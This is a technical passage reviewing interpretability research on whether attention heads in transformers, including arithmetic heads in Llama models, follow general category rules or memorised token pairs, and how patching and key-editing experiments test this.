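Here λ is the strength of weight decay, η is the step size, r is the maximum length of the vector from which the model computes its prediction, and p is the highest probability the model gives either token on the training data. As the model learns never to output these tokens, p falls towards zero. Once r²p is smaller than λ, the factor is below 1 and the vectors move closer together. Many models use the same vectors for input and output, so the unused tokens also become hard to tell apart as inputs.

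When Lazić and colleagues froze all the embeddings at their random starting values, the models could solve puzzles with new names, though the standard design needed more variety in training. The earlier failures are therefore weak evidence that the models lacked a general method. An attention head could similarly fail to attend to an unused token because the token's vector is abnormal, whatever rule the head follows for ordinary tokens.

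The problem also exists in released models. Google's Gemma 3 family has 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the smallest model that Lazić and colleagues examined, these tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with one another, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. When they fine-tuned this model on logic puzzles, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the reserved tokens as names, and fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives. Reserved tokens would therefore be a bad choice for made-up operators, even though they may look ideal.

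### How variety in training affects memorising

Whether a head passes a test on held-out pairs can depend on how varied the training data was and on when training stopped. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) measured both effects in a simple case. The training sequences came from Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain had its own table of probabilities for ten symbols.

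A two-layer transformer could predict the next symbol by memorising the tables and working out which chain had produced the sequence. It could also estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which works for chains it has never seen. With fewer than about 94 chains, the models memorised. With more, they first learned the general method but later lost it if training continued long enough. Gibson and colleagues estimate that this loss stops at around 7,000 chains, when the model can no longer store and retrieve the tables.

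Lazić and colleagues saw something similar in their logic puzzles. With the copying component, models trained on 600, 2,400 or 9,600 names could all handle a single new name early in training, but only the one trained on 9,600 kept this ability. A head could therefore pass the test after 10,000 steps and fail it after 100,000, so it makes sense to test several versions of the model saved during training.

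Chance also affects how quickly a model learns the general method. At 94 chains, Gibson and colleagues ran the same training with 64 random seeds. Some models learned the method quickly, while others hadn't learned it after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a competition between two circuits, in which the one that improves first suppresses the other's learning. When they slowed the general circuit's learning, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorising easier by giving the model each chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold.

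The second layer also attends differently in the two methods. In the general method, it attends to symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, while in the memorising method its attention is spread widely over the sequence. When Gibson and colleagues forced the second layer to attend evenly, a large enough model could still learn to generalise, so broad attention doesn't prove that a model has memorised.

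These thresholds apply to Markov chains and a particular small model, so we can't use them to predict how many operators a head must see in training before it learns a rule about them. For the running example, one could find out by training models with 2, 4, 8 and 16 operators and checking how many are needed before the head treats held-out pairs like familiar ones.

### Testing a finished language model

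Researchers often don't know which pairs were in a finished language model's training text. If the developers have published the text, they can search it. Otherwise, choosing a rare pair and assuming that the model never learned it is risky, because large models can memorise very quickly.

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on random strings of 100 zeros and ones, then switched to a fresh set of strings. A one-layer model with 57 million parameters memorised some of the new strings after a single exposure. It had already been trained to memorise similar strings, so an ordinary language model might need more repetitions. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after attention, appeared to do most of the storing. Restoring the feed-forward weights from before the switch recovered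 some of the strings the model had forgotten. Memorised pairs are therefore a greater concern for heads in later layers, which can use the output of earlier feed-forward layers.

No single pair is certain to be new, so it is better to depart from ordinary arithmetic in several ways and see which changes affect the head. Each change needs a control that is equally unusual but has a different meaning.

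| Change | Test text | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Rare numeral | "x 3 6173 +" | An equally rare word in place of "6173" |
| Number word | "x 3 seven +" | "x 3 silver +" |
| Another script | "x 3 七 +" (Chinese for seven) | Another common Chinese character |
| New operator | "⊕ adds two numbers. 3 7 ⊕" | "⊕ marks the end of a line. 3 7 ⊕" |
| Numeral in a name | "She bought an iPhone 7 + a case" | "She bought 7 iPhones + a case" |
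| Variable | "n = 7. n 3 +" | "n = Paris. n 3 +" |

The results would show what kind of category the head uses. If it attends to "6173" but not to "seven", the category is probably numerals. If it attends to the variable "n" only when n stands for 7, and ignores the "7" in "iPhone 7", the category is closer to quantities. A head that treats the "7" in "iPhone 7" and "7 iPhones" alike may still follow a general rule about numerals.

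Whether a result counts as a failure also depends on the head's layer. Only a head in a later layer could use information in the prompt about "⊕" or "n", and only if earlier layers had copied it to the right place. If the tokenizer splits "6173" or "⊕" into several pieces, the researcher has to decide whether to add up the attention to the pieces or choose another example.

The templates need to vary as well. The same pairs can appear in postfix expressions, sentences about a calculator and computer code, with the numbers at different distances from the operator. Testing a thousand numerals in one template gives good evidence about whether the pattern holds across numerals, but very little about whether it holds in other templates, as Luger and colleagues found with the odd-one-out head.

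### Measuring the drop

A head will often attend less to unfamiliar numbers than to familiar ones, so we need to decide how large a drop is compatible with a rule. A token's lead is its score minus the score of a reference token, such as "x", in the same text. This equals the logarithm of the ratio between their attention weights. In the made-up head, "3" and "7" each have a lead of 2.

Suppose a real head gives these average leads when the query is an operator:

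| | Numbers | Other tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The lead falls from 2.0 to 1.5 for unfamiliar numbers, but unfamiliar tokens that aren't numbers also attract some attention. Subtracting their lead leaves 1.2, so the head keeps 60% of its preference for numbers, compared with 75% before the correction. Repeating the measurements with a comma as the query would show how much of that 60% depends on the operator.

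The same average can come from two different results. All the unfamiliar numbers might have a somewhat weaker lead, as expected if the category has degrees of membership. Or 60% of them might have the full lead and the rest none, which would suggest a narrower rule or a table with gaps. The spread among familiar numbers is a useful baseline. If their leads range from 1.2 to 2.8, a lead of 1.5 for an unfamiliar number is not unusual.

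If word counts from a similar body of text are available, one can also plot each number's lead against how often that number appears near operators. Under a general rule, the line should be fairly flat, whereas separately learned links should weaken as the pairs become rarer. However, rare numbers may also have poorly trained embeddings, so a slope on its own doesn't establish a pair table. Comparing rare numbers with equally rare words helps separate the two effects.

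### Predicting a model's rule from familiar strings

The tests so far check whether the same attention pattern appears in new text. Li and colleagues tried a more ambitious test, using attention on familiar text to predict how the whole model would behave on unfamiliar text.

The 270 bracket models had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. Each of the 18 settings had 15 training runs with different starting weights and data order. A model that checked how the brackets nest (the nesting rule) would reject all 1,000 new strings, while one that only counted brackets would accept them all.

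Sixty-six models accepted every new string, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, though only three rejected all of them. The 18 models that relied on the first bracket clustered around a rejection rate of about 55%, which is roughly the share of new strings that begin with a closing bracket. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay.

Li and colleagues suspect that this heuristic is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings, where it would give the wrong answer for half of the incorrect strings. If so, unfamiliar text can reveal behaviour that has no visible effect on ordinary text. An operator head that behaves strangely on "七" may still follow a simple rule in homework problems.

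To make their predictions, Li and colleagues looked at where each head attended from the end of the string. They called a position a violation if the string up to that point had more closing than opening brackets. They flagged a head if its attention separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Of these heads, 77% continued to track violations on the new strings.

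Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a flagged head rejected more than half of the new strings. The flag had a recall of 68%, so it missed about a third of the models that behaved this way. Some models may follow the nesting rule with nearly even attention, which this method can't detect.

Part of the success arises because some settings nearly always lead to the same rule. Li and colleagues checked this by fitting predictors on 150 models and testing them on the other 120. They measured how often a predictor ranked a random nesting model above a random model of another kind, where guessing would score 0.5. A predictor based on the flagged heads scored 0.85, but one that used only the model's depth, number of heads and weight decay scored 0.95. When the test models had a combination of depth and weight decay absent from the models used for fitting, the settings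 predictor fell to 0.54, while the flagged heads still scored 0.73. Attention was therefore more useful than the settings for models unlike those already studied, which is the usual situation with a large language model.

They repeated the experiment with 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the correct question begins with "Does". A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary would produce "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

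Here Li and colleagues flagged heads in the first three layers that gave the main auxiliary more than 20% of their attention in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had such a head. The flag predicted which models mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences with 76% precision and 85% recall. This implies that about 45 of the 59 models with a flagged head mostly followed the rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. A flagged head is a useful sign that a model follows the rule, but a weaker one than in the bracket models.

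### Patterns that predict a rule without carrying it out

To test whether the flagged heads carry out the rule they predict, Li and colleagues forced every head in each bracket model to spread its attention evenly over the earlier tokens, which removes any pattern that tracks violations.

Some heads attended to the violations in the new strings. Models with these heads rejected fewer of the new strings after the change, as one would expect if the heads had helped to carry out the nesting rule. Other heads attended to the positions that weren't violations. Their presence was about as good a predictor that a model followed the nesting rule, but models with these heads rejected more of the new strings after the change, so the heads' attention had been working against the rule.

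Li and colleagues suggest that such heads may develop as a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. In the question models, evening out the attention of the flagged heads changed behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

Attention from "−" to "8" on a held-out pair is good evidence that the operator head's query and key weights generalize. It also suggests that the model as a whole may treat operators and numbers as categories. But the model might do its arithmetic without this head, or even despite it.

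A head's effect can also differ between familiar and unfamiliar text. Making all the attention uniform in the bracket models lowered their accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but changed many of their answers on new ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models (ρ = 0.24). Li and colleagues think the models may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings and become unreliable on new ones. A head that seems dispensable in ordinary arithmetic could therefore still matter when the model first sees "÷" and "4096" together.

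## Changing the category inside the model

An operator head could pass every test on unseen combinations and still contribute nothing to the model's arithmetic. The value vectors of numbers may be close to zero, later layers may not use the head's output, or another head may supply the same information. Li and colleagues' question models had heads whose attention predicted the rule, yet evening out that attention hardly changed the output.

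Researchers therefore change something inside a running model and measure the effect. For the operator head, they measure the model's answer to see whether the model uses the attention, and the attention itself to see whether the head's preference depends on a token being a number.

### Whether attention explains an answer

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started the best-known dispute on this subject. Jain and Wallace mostly studied models that read a text with a recurrent network, which processes words in order, and then use one attention layer to combine the results into a prediction. One model scored a film review 0.01, or clearly negative, and attended strongly to the word "waste". Keeping the rest of the model fixed, they found different attention weights that favoured "was" and gave the same score. Randomly shuffling the original weights among the words changed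 the score by a median of 0.006.

They found similar cases in all their datasets and concluded that an attention map doesn't show why a model made its prediction. There were exceptions. When a model recognised diabetes in a patient's notes, changing its attention usually did change the prediction, probably because a few words give the diagnosis away.

The recurrent network may explain much of this result. It mixes information between words before the attention layer, so the vector at "was" may already contain information about "waste". In simpler models that processed each word separately, attention agreed much better with other measures of a word's importance. The same problem can arise in the later layers of a transformer.

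Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model's attention weights can be one explanation of its prediction even if other weights produce the same prediction. Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, ignoring the parameters that normally compute attention weights. The film reviews average 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings produce the same prediction.

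Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed checks. In one, they trained the same kind of model with equal attention to every word. When separating business news from world news, this model had an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for ordinary attention. The model hardly needed attention for this task, so shuffling the weights couldn't show much. On the diabetes task, equal attention lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

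Another check used the trained attention weights in a simpler model that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753 with the trained weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to make similar predictions using different attention. The original weights therefore contained useful information about the words that was missing from the alternatives. But on a task about anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals.

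Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the dispute and later work, and conclude that attention is a partial but valuable signal that needs testing by intervention. They also point out that an explanation can seem sensible to people without describing what the model uses. "Operators attend to numbers" seems sensible, so it could have this problem.

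### Blocking attention to the numbers

To find out whether the model uses the attention, we can set the scores between "+" and the numbers to minus infinity, as a mask would, and check whether the model still gives the right answer. In the made-up head, this removes "3" and "7" from the softmax. The remaining scores are 1 for "x" and 0 for "+", so the weight on "x" rises to 73% and the weight on "+" rises to 27%.

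The head now copies mostly from "x", and this extra information could by itself cause a wrong answer. An alternative is to set the two weights to zero without rescaling the others, which leaves the head with about 8% of its usual attention. If both versions damage the arithmetic, the missing numbers are the more likely cause. Blocking a similar amount of attention to other tokens and comparing the damage also helps.

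This test can't distinguish a category rule from a table of individual pairs, because a model that relied on separate links from "+" to "3" and from "+" to "7" would be impaired just as much.

### Replacing one number's key with another's

The next intervention keeps the text "x 3 7 +" but replaces the key of "7" with the key of "5" from a run where "5" is in the same position. The value vector stays the same, so the head still copies information about "7" if it attends there. A category rule predicts little change in the attention, while a pair table predicts a change if "+" has a weaker link to "5" than to "7". For comparison, replacing the key of "7" with the key of "x", which is not a number, lowers the made-up head's weight on "7" from 46% to 10%.

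A rare or held-out number is a better replacement than "5", because a pair table could have equally strong links to all the common digits. In the first layer, the score table already gives the new attention, so the replacement is useful mainly for seeing how the model's answer changes. Later layers have no such table, so there the replacement can also reveal unexpected attention.

### Moving a word's key towards the numbers

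One can also try to make the head process a word as if it were a number. This involves subtracting the average key of many words from the average key of many numbers, then adding the result to the key of a single word. If the head follows a category rule, operators should now attend to the word, and other queries should not.

In the made-up head, the average key of "3" and "7" is (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0). If "x" is the only word, subtracting its key from that average gives (0.5, 1.5, 0, 0). Adding this difference to the key of "x" raises the token's score from 1 to 3 and its attention weight from 6% to 33%, the same as each number's.

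This looks like a success for the category rule, but the keys of "3" and "7" in this head share no non-zero entry, so it has no common mark for numbers. The edit works anyway because of how dot products behave:

q·(k + average number key − average word key) = q·k + (average q·k for numbers − average q·k for words)

The edit always raises the word's score by the difference between the two average scores. Averages can't distinguish a category rule from a pair table, as we saw earlier with the three made-up heads that had the same average. The table gives those heads' scores after the edit to "cat" and after the reverse edit, which subtracts the same difference from a number's key. An unedited word scores 1 in all three heads.

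| Head | "+" and edited "cat" | "the" and edited "cat" | "+" and edited "3" | "+" and edited "7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category rule | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Key salience | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair table | 4 | 1 | 4 | −2 |

Editing "cat" exposes key salience when "the" is the query, but exposing the pair table requires the reverse edit, which subtracts what numbers have in common from a number. Under the category rule, this edit makes "3" and "7" no more attractive than a word. In the pair-table head, "3" remains 3 points above a word and "7" falls 3 points below one. It is therefore better to edit many numbers one at a time and look at each result than to report only that words became attractive.

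The equation applies to edits of the key itself. If one edits the residual stream several layers earlier, the layers in between can transform the change unpredictably, so a successful edit is more informative.

### Random directions and wrong categories

Any large enough change to a key might alter the attention, so these edits need controls. The usual control is a change of the same length in a random direction. This is a weak control because, in a head with 64-entry keys, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.12 with the query, so it barely affects the score.

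A stricter control is to add the wrong category to the key of "cat", using the difference between colour names and other words. If "+" then attended to "cat" as strongly as after the number edit, the head would probably be responding to something that colours and numbers share, such as being common in lists. The colour edit should have the same length as the number edit. To confirm that it carries the category, it should also make some other head respond to "cat" as it does to colours.

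### A swap that changes the model's answer

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, made a similar edit to transformers they had trained from scratch. Their task uses the ABA and ABB patterns from the infant experiments. Each prompt gives one example made of arbitrary tokens, followed by the first two tokens of another, and the model has to supply the third. The example's third token has role A in the ABA pattern and role B in the ABB pattern.

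Li and Webb averaged the residual stream at this third token over 1,000 prompts for each pattern. They added the difference between the averages to new prompts, in every layer at once, without changing any tokens. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model switched to the answer the other pattern requires.

With a vocabulary of 500 tokens or more, the flip rate was close to 100%. With 100 tokens, it was only 5%, even though the models still answered new prompts correctly, so they apparently generalised without using the role that the edit changed. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the 100-token flip rate to 95%. Continuing to train the two-pattern models long after they had mastered the task also raised it sharply.

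Li and Webb also restricted some tokens to one role during training. When every token had a fixed role, the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero, although the models remained almost perfect on new prompts that kept those roles. With the 100-token vocabulary, these models failed when the roles were reversed, as expected if they had learned each token's role. Models with larger vocabularies still handled the reversal.

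A model with a low flip rate could still encode a general rule, because it might represent the role in a way that the difference between two averages doesn't capture. A high flip rate doesn't show that attention is responsible, because a network that Li and Webb trained without attention had a flip rate of 100%. Connecting the category to an operator head would require editing that head's queries or keys separately.

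### Heads that represent roles

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that perform this task in Llama 3 70B. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished third, which the model completed correctly 95% of the time.

To separate roles from tokens, they wrote pairs of prompts in which the same token ends an example but has a different role. One prompt might contain "cat dog cat" (ABA) and the other "dog cat cat" (ABB). They then patched the model by copying a head's output at the final "cat" from one prompt to the other. Since the token there is the same in both prompts, any change in the model's answer must come from something else in the head's output, such as the role.

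Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers attend from the third token to the earlier token that matches it, and output something close to that token's role. Symbolic induction heads in middle layers use the roles in the complete examples to predict which role comes next. Retrieval heads in later layers attend to the token with that role in the incomplete example, and this token is the answer. They identified the retrieval heads with different pairs of prompts, in which the pattern stayed the same but the last two tokens were swapped.

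They also removed heads from each group, starting with those that had the largest patching effect. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the least influential heads from the same layers, the probability fell to zero only after almost every head was gone. The difference was large, but the patching and removal experiments each used only 20 prompts.

The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads were similar mainly when the roles matched, but matching tokens also made them somewhat more similar. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the mechanism as an approximate form of symbol processing.

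These roles come from relations between tokens, so the closest parallel in the running example is being an operand (something an operator acts on) rather than being a number. An early head could mark "3" and "7" as operands because of their place in the expression, and a later head could attend from "+" to any marked token. The later head would then also attend to a letter used as an operand, which the rule about numbers doesn't predict.

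### Patches from prompts with different tokens

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, measured how much the patches depend on particular tokens. Wessel copied the outputs of symbolic induction heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with only one, where the models make more mistakes. The two prompts shared tokens in the matched condition, while in the shuffled condition they followed the same pattern but had no tokens in common. The table shows accuracy on ABA prompts.

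| Model | No patch | Shuffled patch | Matched patch | Share of the matched effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 54% | 70.5% | 69% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27% | 56% | 82.5% | 52% |

The last column is the improvement from the shuffled patch divided by the improvement from the matched patch. For Gemma, this is (54 − 16.5) / (70.5 − 16.5), or 69%.

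In Gemma and Qwen, a shuffled patch, taken from unrelated tokens, gives some improvement, but less than a matched patch does. This suggests that the heads' outputs combine an abstract pattern with information about particular tokens, which is how Wessel interprets the difference. The two patches would work equally well if the outputs contained only the pattern, and the shuffled patch would give no improvement, and might do harm, if they contained only token-specific information.

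The percentages don't measure the proportions of the mixture, because accuracy records only whether the right token ranked first. Losing a small part of the signal could therefore spoil many answers or none. In Gemma, the share ranged from 69% to 85%, depending on the pattern and on whether the prompt had one example or none. Information about the wrong tokens in a shuffled patch could also interfere with the answer. Some of the advantage of matched patches may come from traces of the answer, at least in the tests without examples, where both prompts end with the same two tokens.

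Llama's accuracy was already 59.5% before patching, and patching randomly chosen heads raised it to 66.5%, so the heads of interest account for less of the improvement than the table suggests. The tests without examples are more convincing because accuracy rose from 2.5% to 35.5% with a matched patch and 38.5% with a shuffled one, but only to 5% with random heads. With 200 prompts in each condition, the three-point difference between the matched and shuffled patches could easily be chance.

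The same comparison would work for the operator head. One could replace the query of "−" in "x 5 9 −" with the query of "+" from another expression and measure how much of the head's preference for numbers remains. If about 70% remained, the head would probably combine a rule for operators with something specific to "−".

### A general rule that depends on position

A rule can apply to every token and still be narrow in another way. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) trained a small transformer on puzzles that define their own symbols and functions. A puzzle might state that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The function S gives the colours of the third, first and third symbols, in that order, so "A S B" should give "blue red blue". The model answered 94% of 2,000 new puzzles correctly, although none of their combinations of definitions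 had appeared in training.

In the circuit they found, one set of heads computes which place in the definition each output colour came from. Another set computes which colour belongs to each place in the question. An output head then attends to the colour whose place matches. This circuit doesn't need a separate description of what S does. When Tang and colleagues removed heads that pass on the places in the question, this information disappeared from later heads.

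They also exchanged the place information for A and B without changing the tokens. As predicted, the output head's attention moved from red to blue. Randomly shuffling the place information did not produce this shift. This is good evidence that the attention depends on place rather than on particular colours.

The model's answers changed less than the attention did, with accuracy falling from 94% to 76%. Tang and colleagues attribute the smaller change to two other heads that do similar work to the output head. They also found that removing any single head did little harm.

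But the model failed completely when the function symbol came first, as in "S A B" instead of "A S B". It had learned a rule that works for new combinations of symbols only if the function comes second. An operator head that treats all numbers alike in postfix expressions could likewise fail when the layout changes, and swapping one number for another would never reveal that failure.

### Causal heads and heads that ignore format

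In larger models, the heads that affect the answer may differ from those that represent a category most generally. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared these two sets of heads in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. It used seven relations between words, such as opposites, and presented each as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

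They ranked the heads in two ways. For the first ranking, they used patching: they spoiled the examples in a prompt, for instance by changing "hot, cold" to "house, cold", then restored one head's usual output and measured how much the right answer recovered. For the second, they measured whether a head's output was similar for the same relation regardless of format.

The top 20 heads in the two rankings shared no heads in Llama 3.1 70B and at most four in the other models. Two random lists of 20 from the 70B model's 5,120 heads would rarely overlap either, so this shows that the rankings are unrelated at the top, rather than opposed. The causal heads' outputs depended heavily on question format. For the same relation, their combined outputs for an open question and a multiple-choice question were nearly orthogonal.

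In one test, the prompt mixed examples of opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". Adding the causal heads' output from English prompts about opposites raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. When the output came from multiple-choice prompts, it instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts begin with one. Adding the format-independent heads' output raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format it came from.

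The format-independent heads can influence an answer, but apparently only when the relation is already present in the prompt, since they had little effect on prompts without examples. Patching between formats identified between one and four of the five main causal heads in each combination of formats, but not the format-independent heads, and the effects on multiple-choice prompts were very small. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the format-independent heads may detect a relation for other heads to act on, or may be a backup. They also caution that their method could miss heads that specialise in a single relation.

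This qualifies the result of Yang and colleagues, whose symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that this kind of patching identifies. Those heads worked with arbitrary tokens, but all the prompts had the same layout. Similarly, the head that attends from operators to numbers in every kind of text may not be the one that matters most for postfix arithmetic.

### Unnatural states and backup heads

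An intervention can put a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. For example, Wessel averaged the output of 29 heads in Gemma over prompts with ten examples, then added this average to prompts with none. At its natural strength, the added vector gave 2% accuracy on the ABA pattern. Multiplying it by 25 raised accuracy to 86%, but multiplying it by 100 gave only 21.5%. A random vector of the same length as the successful one gave 0%, so the success wasn't due to size alone. But the vector worked best at 25 times its natural strength, so the experiment shows what the model can respond to, which may differ from what it normally does.

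The edited key of "cat" could have the same problem, since there may be no real token with a key like it. One can compare it with the keys of real numbers and vary the strength of the edit to see whether the attention changes gradually. Replacing one number's key with another's is safer because both keys are real, though the new key may still be unusual alongside the rest of the text. Removing a head by setting its output to zero is also unnatural, and Kadem and Zheng note that replacing the output with its average only partly solves the problem.

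Other heads can also hide the effect of an intervention. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, even though removing both makes the answer wrong. Some backup heads become active only after another head is removed. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the operator head doesn't contribute to it.

Later heads can compensate for an edit, but they can't change the edited head's attention, because that head has already computed it. Compensation is therefore less of a problem when testing whether the attention depends on a token being a number than when testing whether the model uses that attention. If the model can still do the arithmetic after one operator head is blocked, the next step is to find the other heads that attend from operators to numbers and block them all at once.

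## How language models attend during arithmetic

The best-studied arithmetic heads in large language models attend from the end of a prompt, not from the operator. After "3 + 5 =", the model has to predict "8" from the vector at "=", so information about both numbers has to reach that token. The rule to test is therefore that a token just before an answer attends to numbers, which is slightly different from the rule in the running example. The models in these experiments are older or much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the results don't show how the leading models do arithmetic.

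### Heads that attend to numbers or operators

In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) looked for such heads in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B. For addition, they generated 10,000 prompts from 36 templates. Some were equations, and others were questions or short stories, such as "The war lasted 5 years from 1723 to 172", which should continue with "8". They kept the prompts that the models answered correctly.

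They paired each prompt with a similar one that required no calculation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to" for "42 plus 34 is equal to". They then replaced one head's output at the last token with its output from the altered prompt, while holding the other heads fixed. In LLaMA2-7B, doing this to head 12.22 (head 22 of layer 12) lowered the model's score for the right answer by 14%. Fewer than 5% of heads mattered much. Removing the most important ones cut accuracy by about 70%, while removing random heads changed it by at most about 2%.

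Zhang and colleagues then averaged these heads' attention from the last token over 1,000 prompts. Heads 12.22 and 13.11 attended mainly to the two numbers, while 11.8 and 14.2 attended mainly to the operator, whether it was a sign or a word like "plus". The operator heads also attended to "∧" and "power" in prompts about exponents, an operation outside the original four.

The varied wording makes a pure position rule unlikely, because the numbers are much farther from the end of a story than from the end of an equation. Key salience is harder to exclude, because Zhang and colleagues report attention only from the last token, and the number heads might attend to numbers from every other token as well. The altered prompts could have helped, because if head 13.11 attends to "42" and "34" just as strongly after "42 nothing 34 is equal to", its preference doesn't depend on there being a sum to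 do. But Zhang and colleagues used these prompts only to supply replacement outputs.

The models' tokenizers also limit what the attention maps can show. Llama 2 splits every number into single digits, so "4096" contains no unfamiliar token. A table linking a query token to all numbers therefore needs only ten entries.

In one example, the attention pattern may follow a narrower rule. In a word problem about 12 and 53 bottle caps, Zhang and colleagues point to attention on the tens digits, "1" and "5", when the model is about to write the "6" of 65. A head that attends to numbers in general should also attend to the "2" and "3". An easy test would be to let the model write the "6" and see whether the attention moves to those two digits.

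### Three heads and three fixed places

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Every prompt had four tokens, as in "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. They ranked attention heads by patching in activations from other prompts, such as "21 + 17 =", and seeing how the model's answer changed.

In Llama3-8B, six of the 1,024 attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, provided that all the feed-forward layers stayed in place. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the model kept about 97% of its normal performance on these operations. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 90%. The performance measure compares the score of the right answer with the highest score of any token.

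Three heads were important for all four operations. From "=", head L16H21 attends to the first number, L2H2 to the operator, and L15H13 to the second number. Nikankin and colleagues also blocked earlier attention that could have carried information into those three positions. This made no difference, so each head seems to copy information only about the token it attends to.

In these prompts, the second number is always one token before "=", the operator two before, and the first number three before. Each head attended to the same place in every prompt, so a position rule describes L15H13 at least as well as "attend to numbers" does. The number rule fits rather badly on its own, because L15H13 does not attend to the first number and L16H21 does not attend to the second. A rule based on kinds of token would also have to mention their order, as in "attend to the last number".

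Small changes to the prompt would separate these explanations. For L15H13, and assuming that each word is a single token, they predict attention to the following tokens:

| Prompt | Fixed distance from the end | Fixed place from the start | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "226 − 68 =" | "68" | "68" | "68" |
| "226 − 68 apples =" | "apples" | "68" | "68" |
| "The result of 226 − 68 =" | "68" | "of" | "68" |
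| "226 − cat =" | "cat" | "cat" | "226" |

All four prompts end in "=", so a change in attention can't come from a different query token. The last prompt has no right answer, but the test concerns only where the head attends.

Nikankin and colleagues didn't report this comparison, and similar later work hasn't tracked which tokens these three heads attend to. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama-3-8B and two smaller models the same sums as equations, Python code and word problems, but analysed neurons in the feed-forward layers. They also describe a 2025 study by Mamidanna and colleagues, which found a sparse set of attention connections that carries the numbers to the last token but fails on word problems and code. That failure would be expected under a position rule, but it could also happen if the heads attended to the numbers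 correctly and the longer texts needed extra processing, which is how Naganna and colleagues explain it. Zhang and colleagues used prompts that were varied enough, but tested different models.

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) also reports heads that specialise in one part of an expression, in a smaller transformer trained on arithmetic with variables. In the model's first layer, two heads attend to the first variable in an equation, two to the second, and four to the third. Separate groups of heads in the second layer fetch the variables' values. The description "attends to variables" fits these heads as a group but is too broad for any one of them.

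Even when attention brings both numbers to the last token, one may be harder to detect there. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) converts a model's internal vectors into predictions after each attention layer. Each number became the top prediction in 45–49% of queries, but usually only one did in any given query. The paper suggests that the model represents the other number less explicitly, since the answer depends on both. A number's absence from the top predictions is therefore weak evidence that no attention head copied it.

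### What happens to the copied numbers

A simple rule for copying numbers doesn't imply a simple rule for adding them. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues could reliably read the answer from the last token's vector only at layer 16 and later, after the feed-forward layers had started to process the numbers. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough for good performance.

Most of these neurons follow narrow patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range, such as 158 for 226 − 68. Others respond when a number is even or has a certain digit in a certain place, or when the two operands are equal. A neuron counted as following a pattern if at least 60% of the prompts that activated it most belonged to that pattern. By this test, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one pattern. With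 so many possible ranges and remainders to choose from, some matches might be due to chance.

The interventions are more convincing. For each pattern, Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons that followed it. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that fit the pattern, and by less on other sums. They conclude that the model uses a "bag of heuristics", each of which makes the right answer slightly more likely, rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised list of sums.

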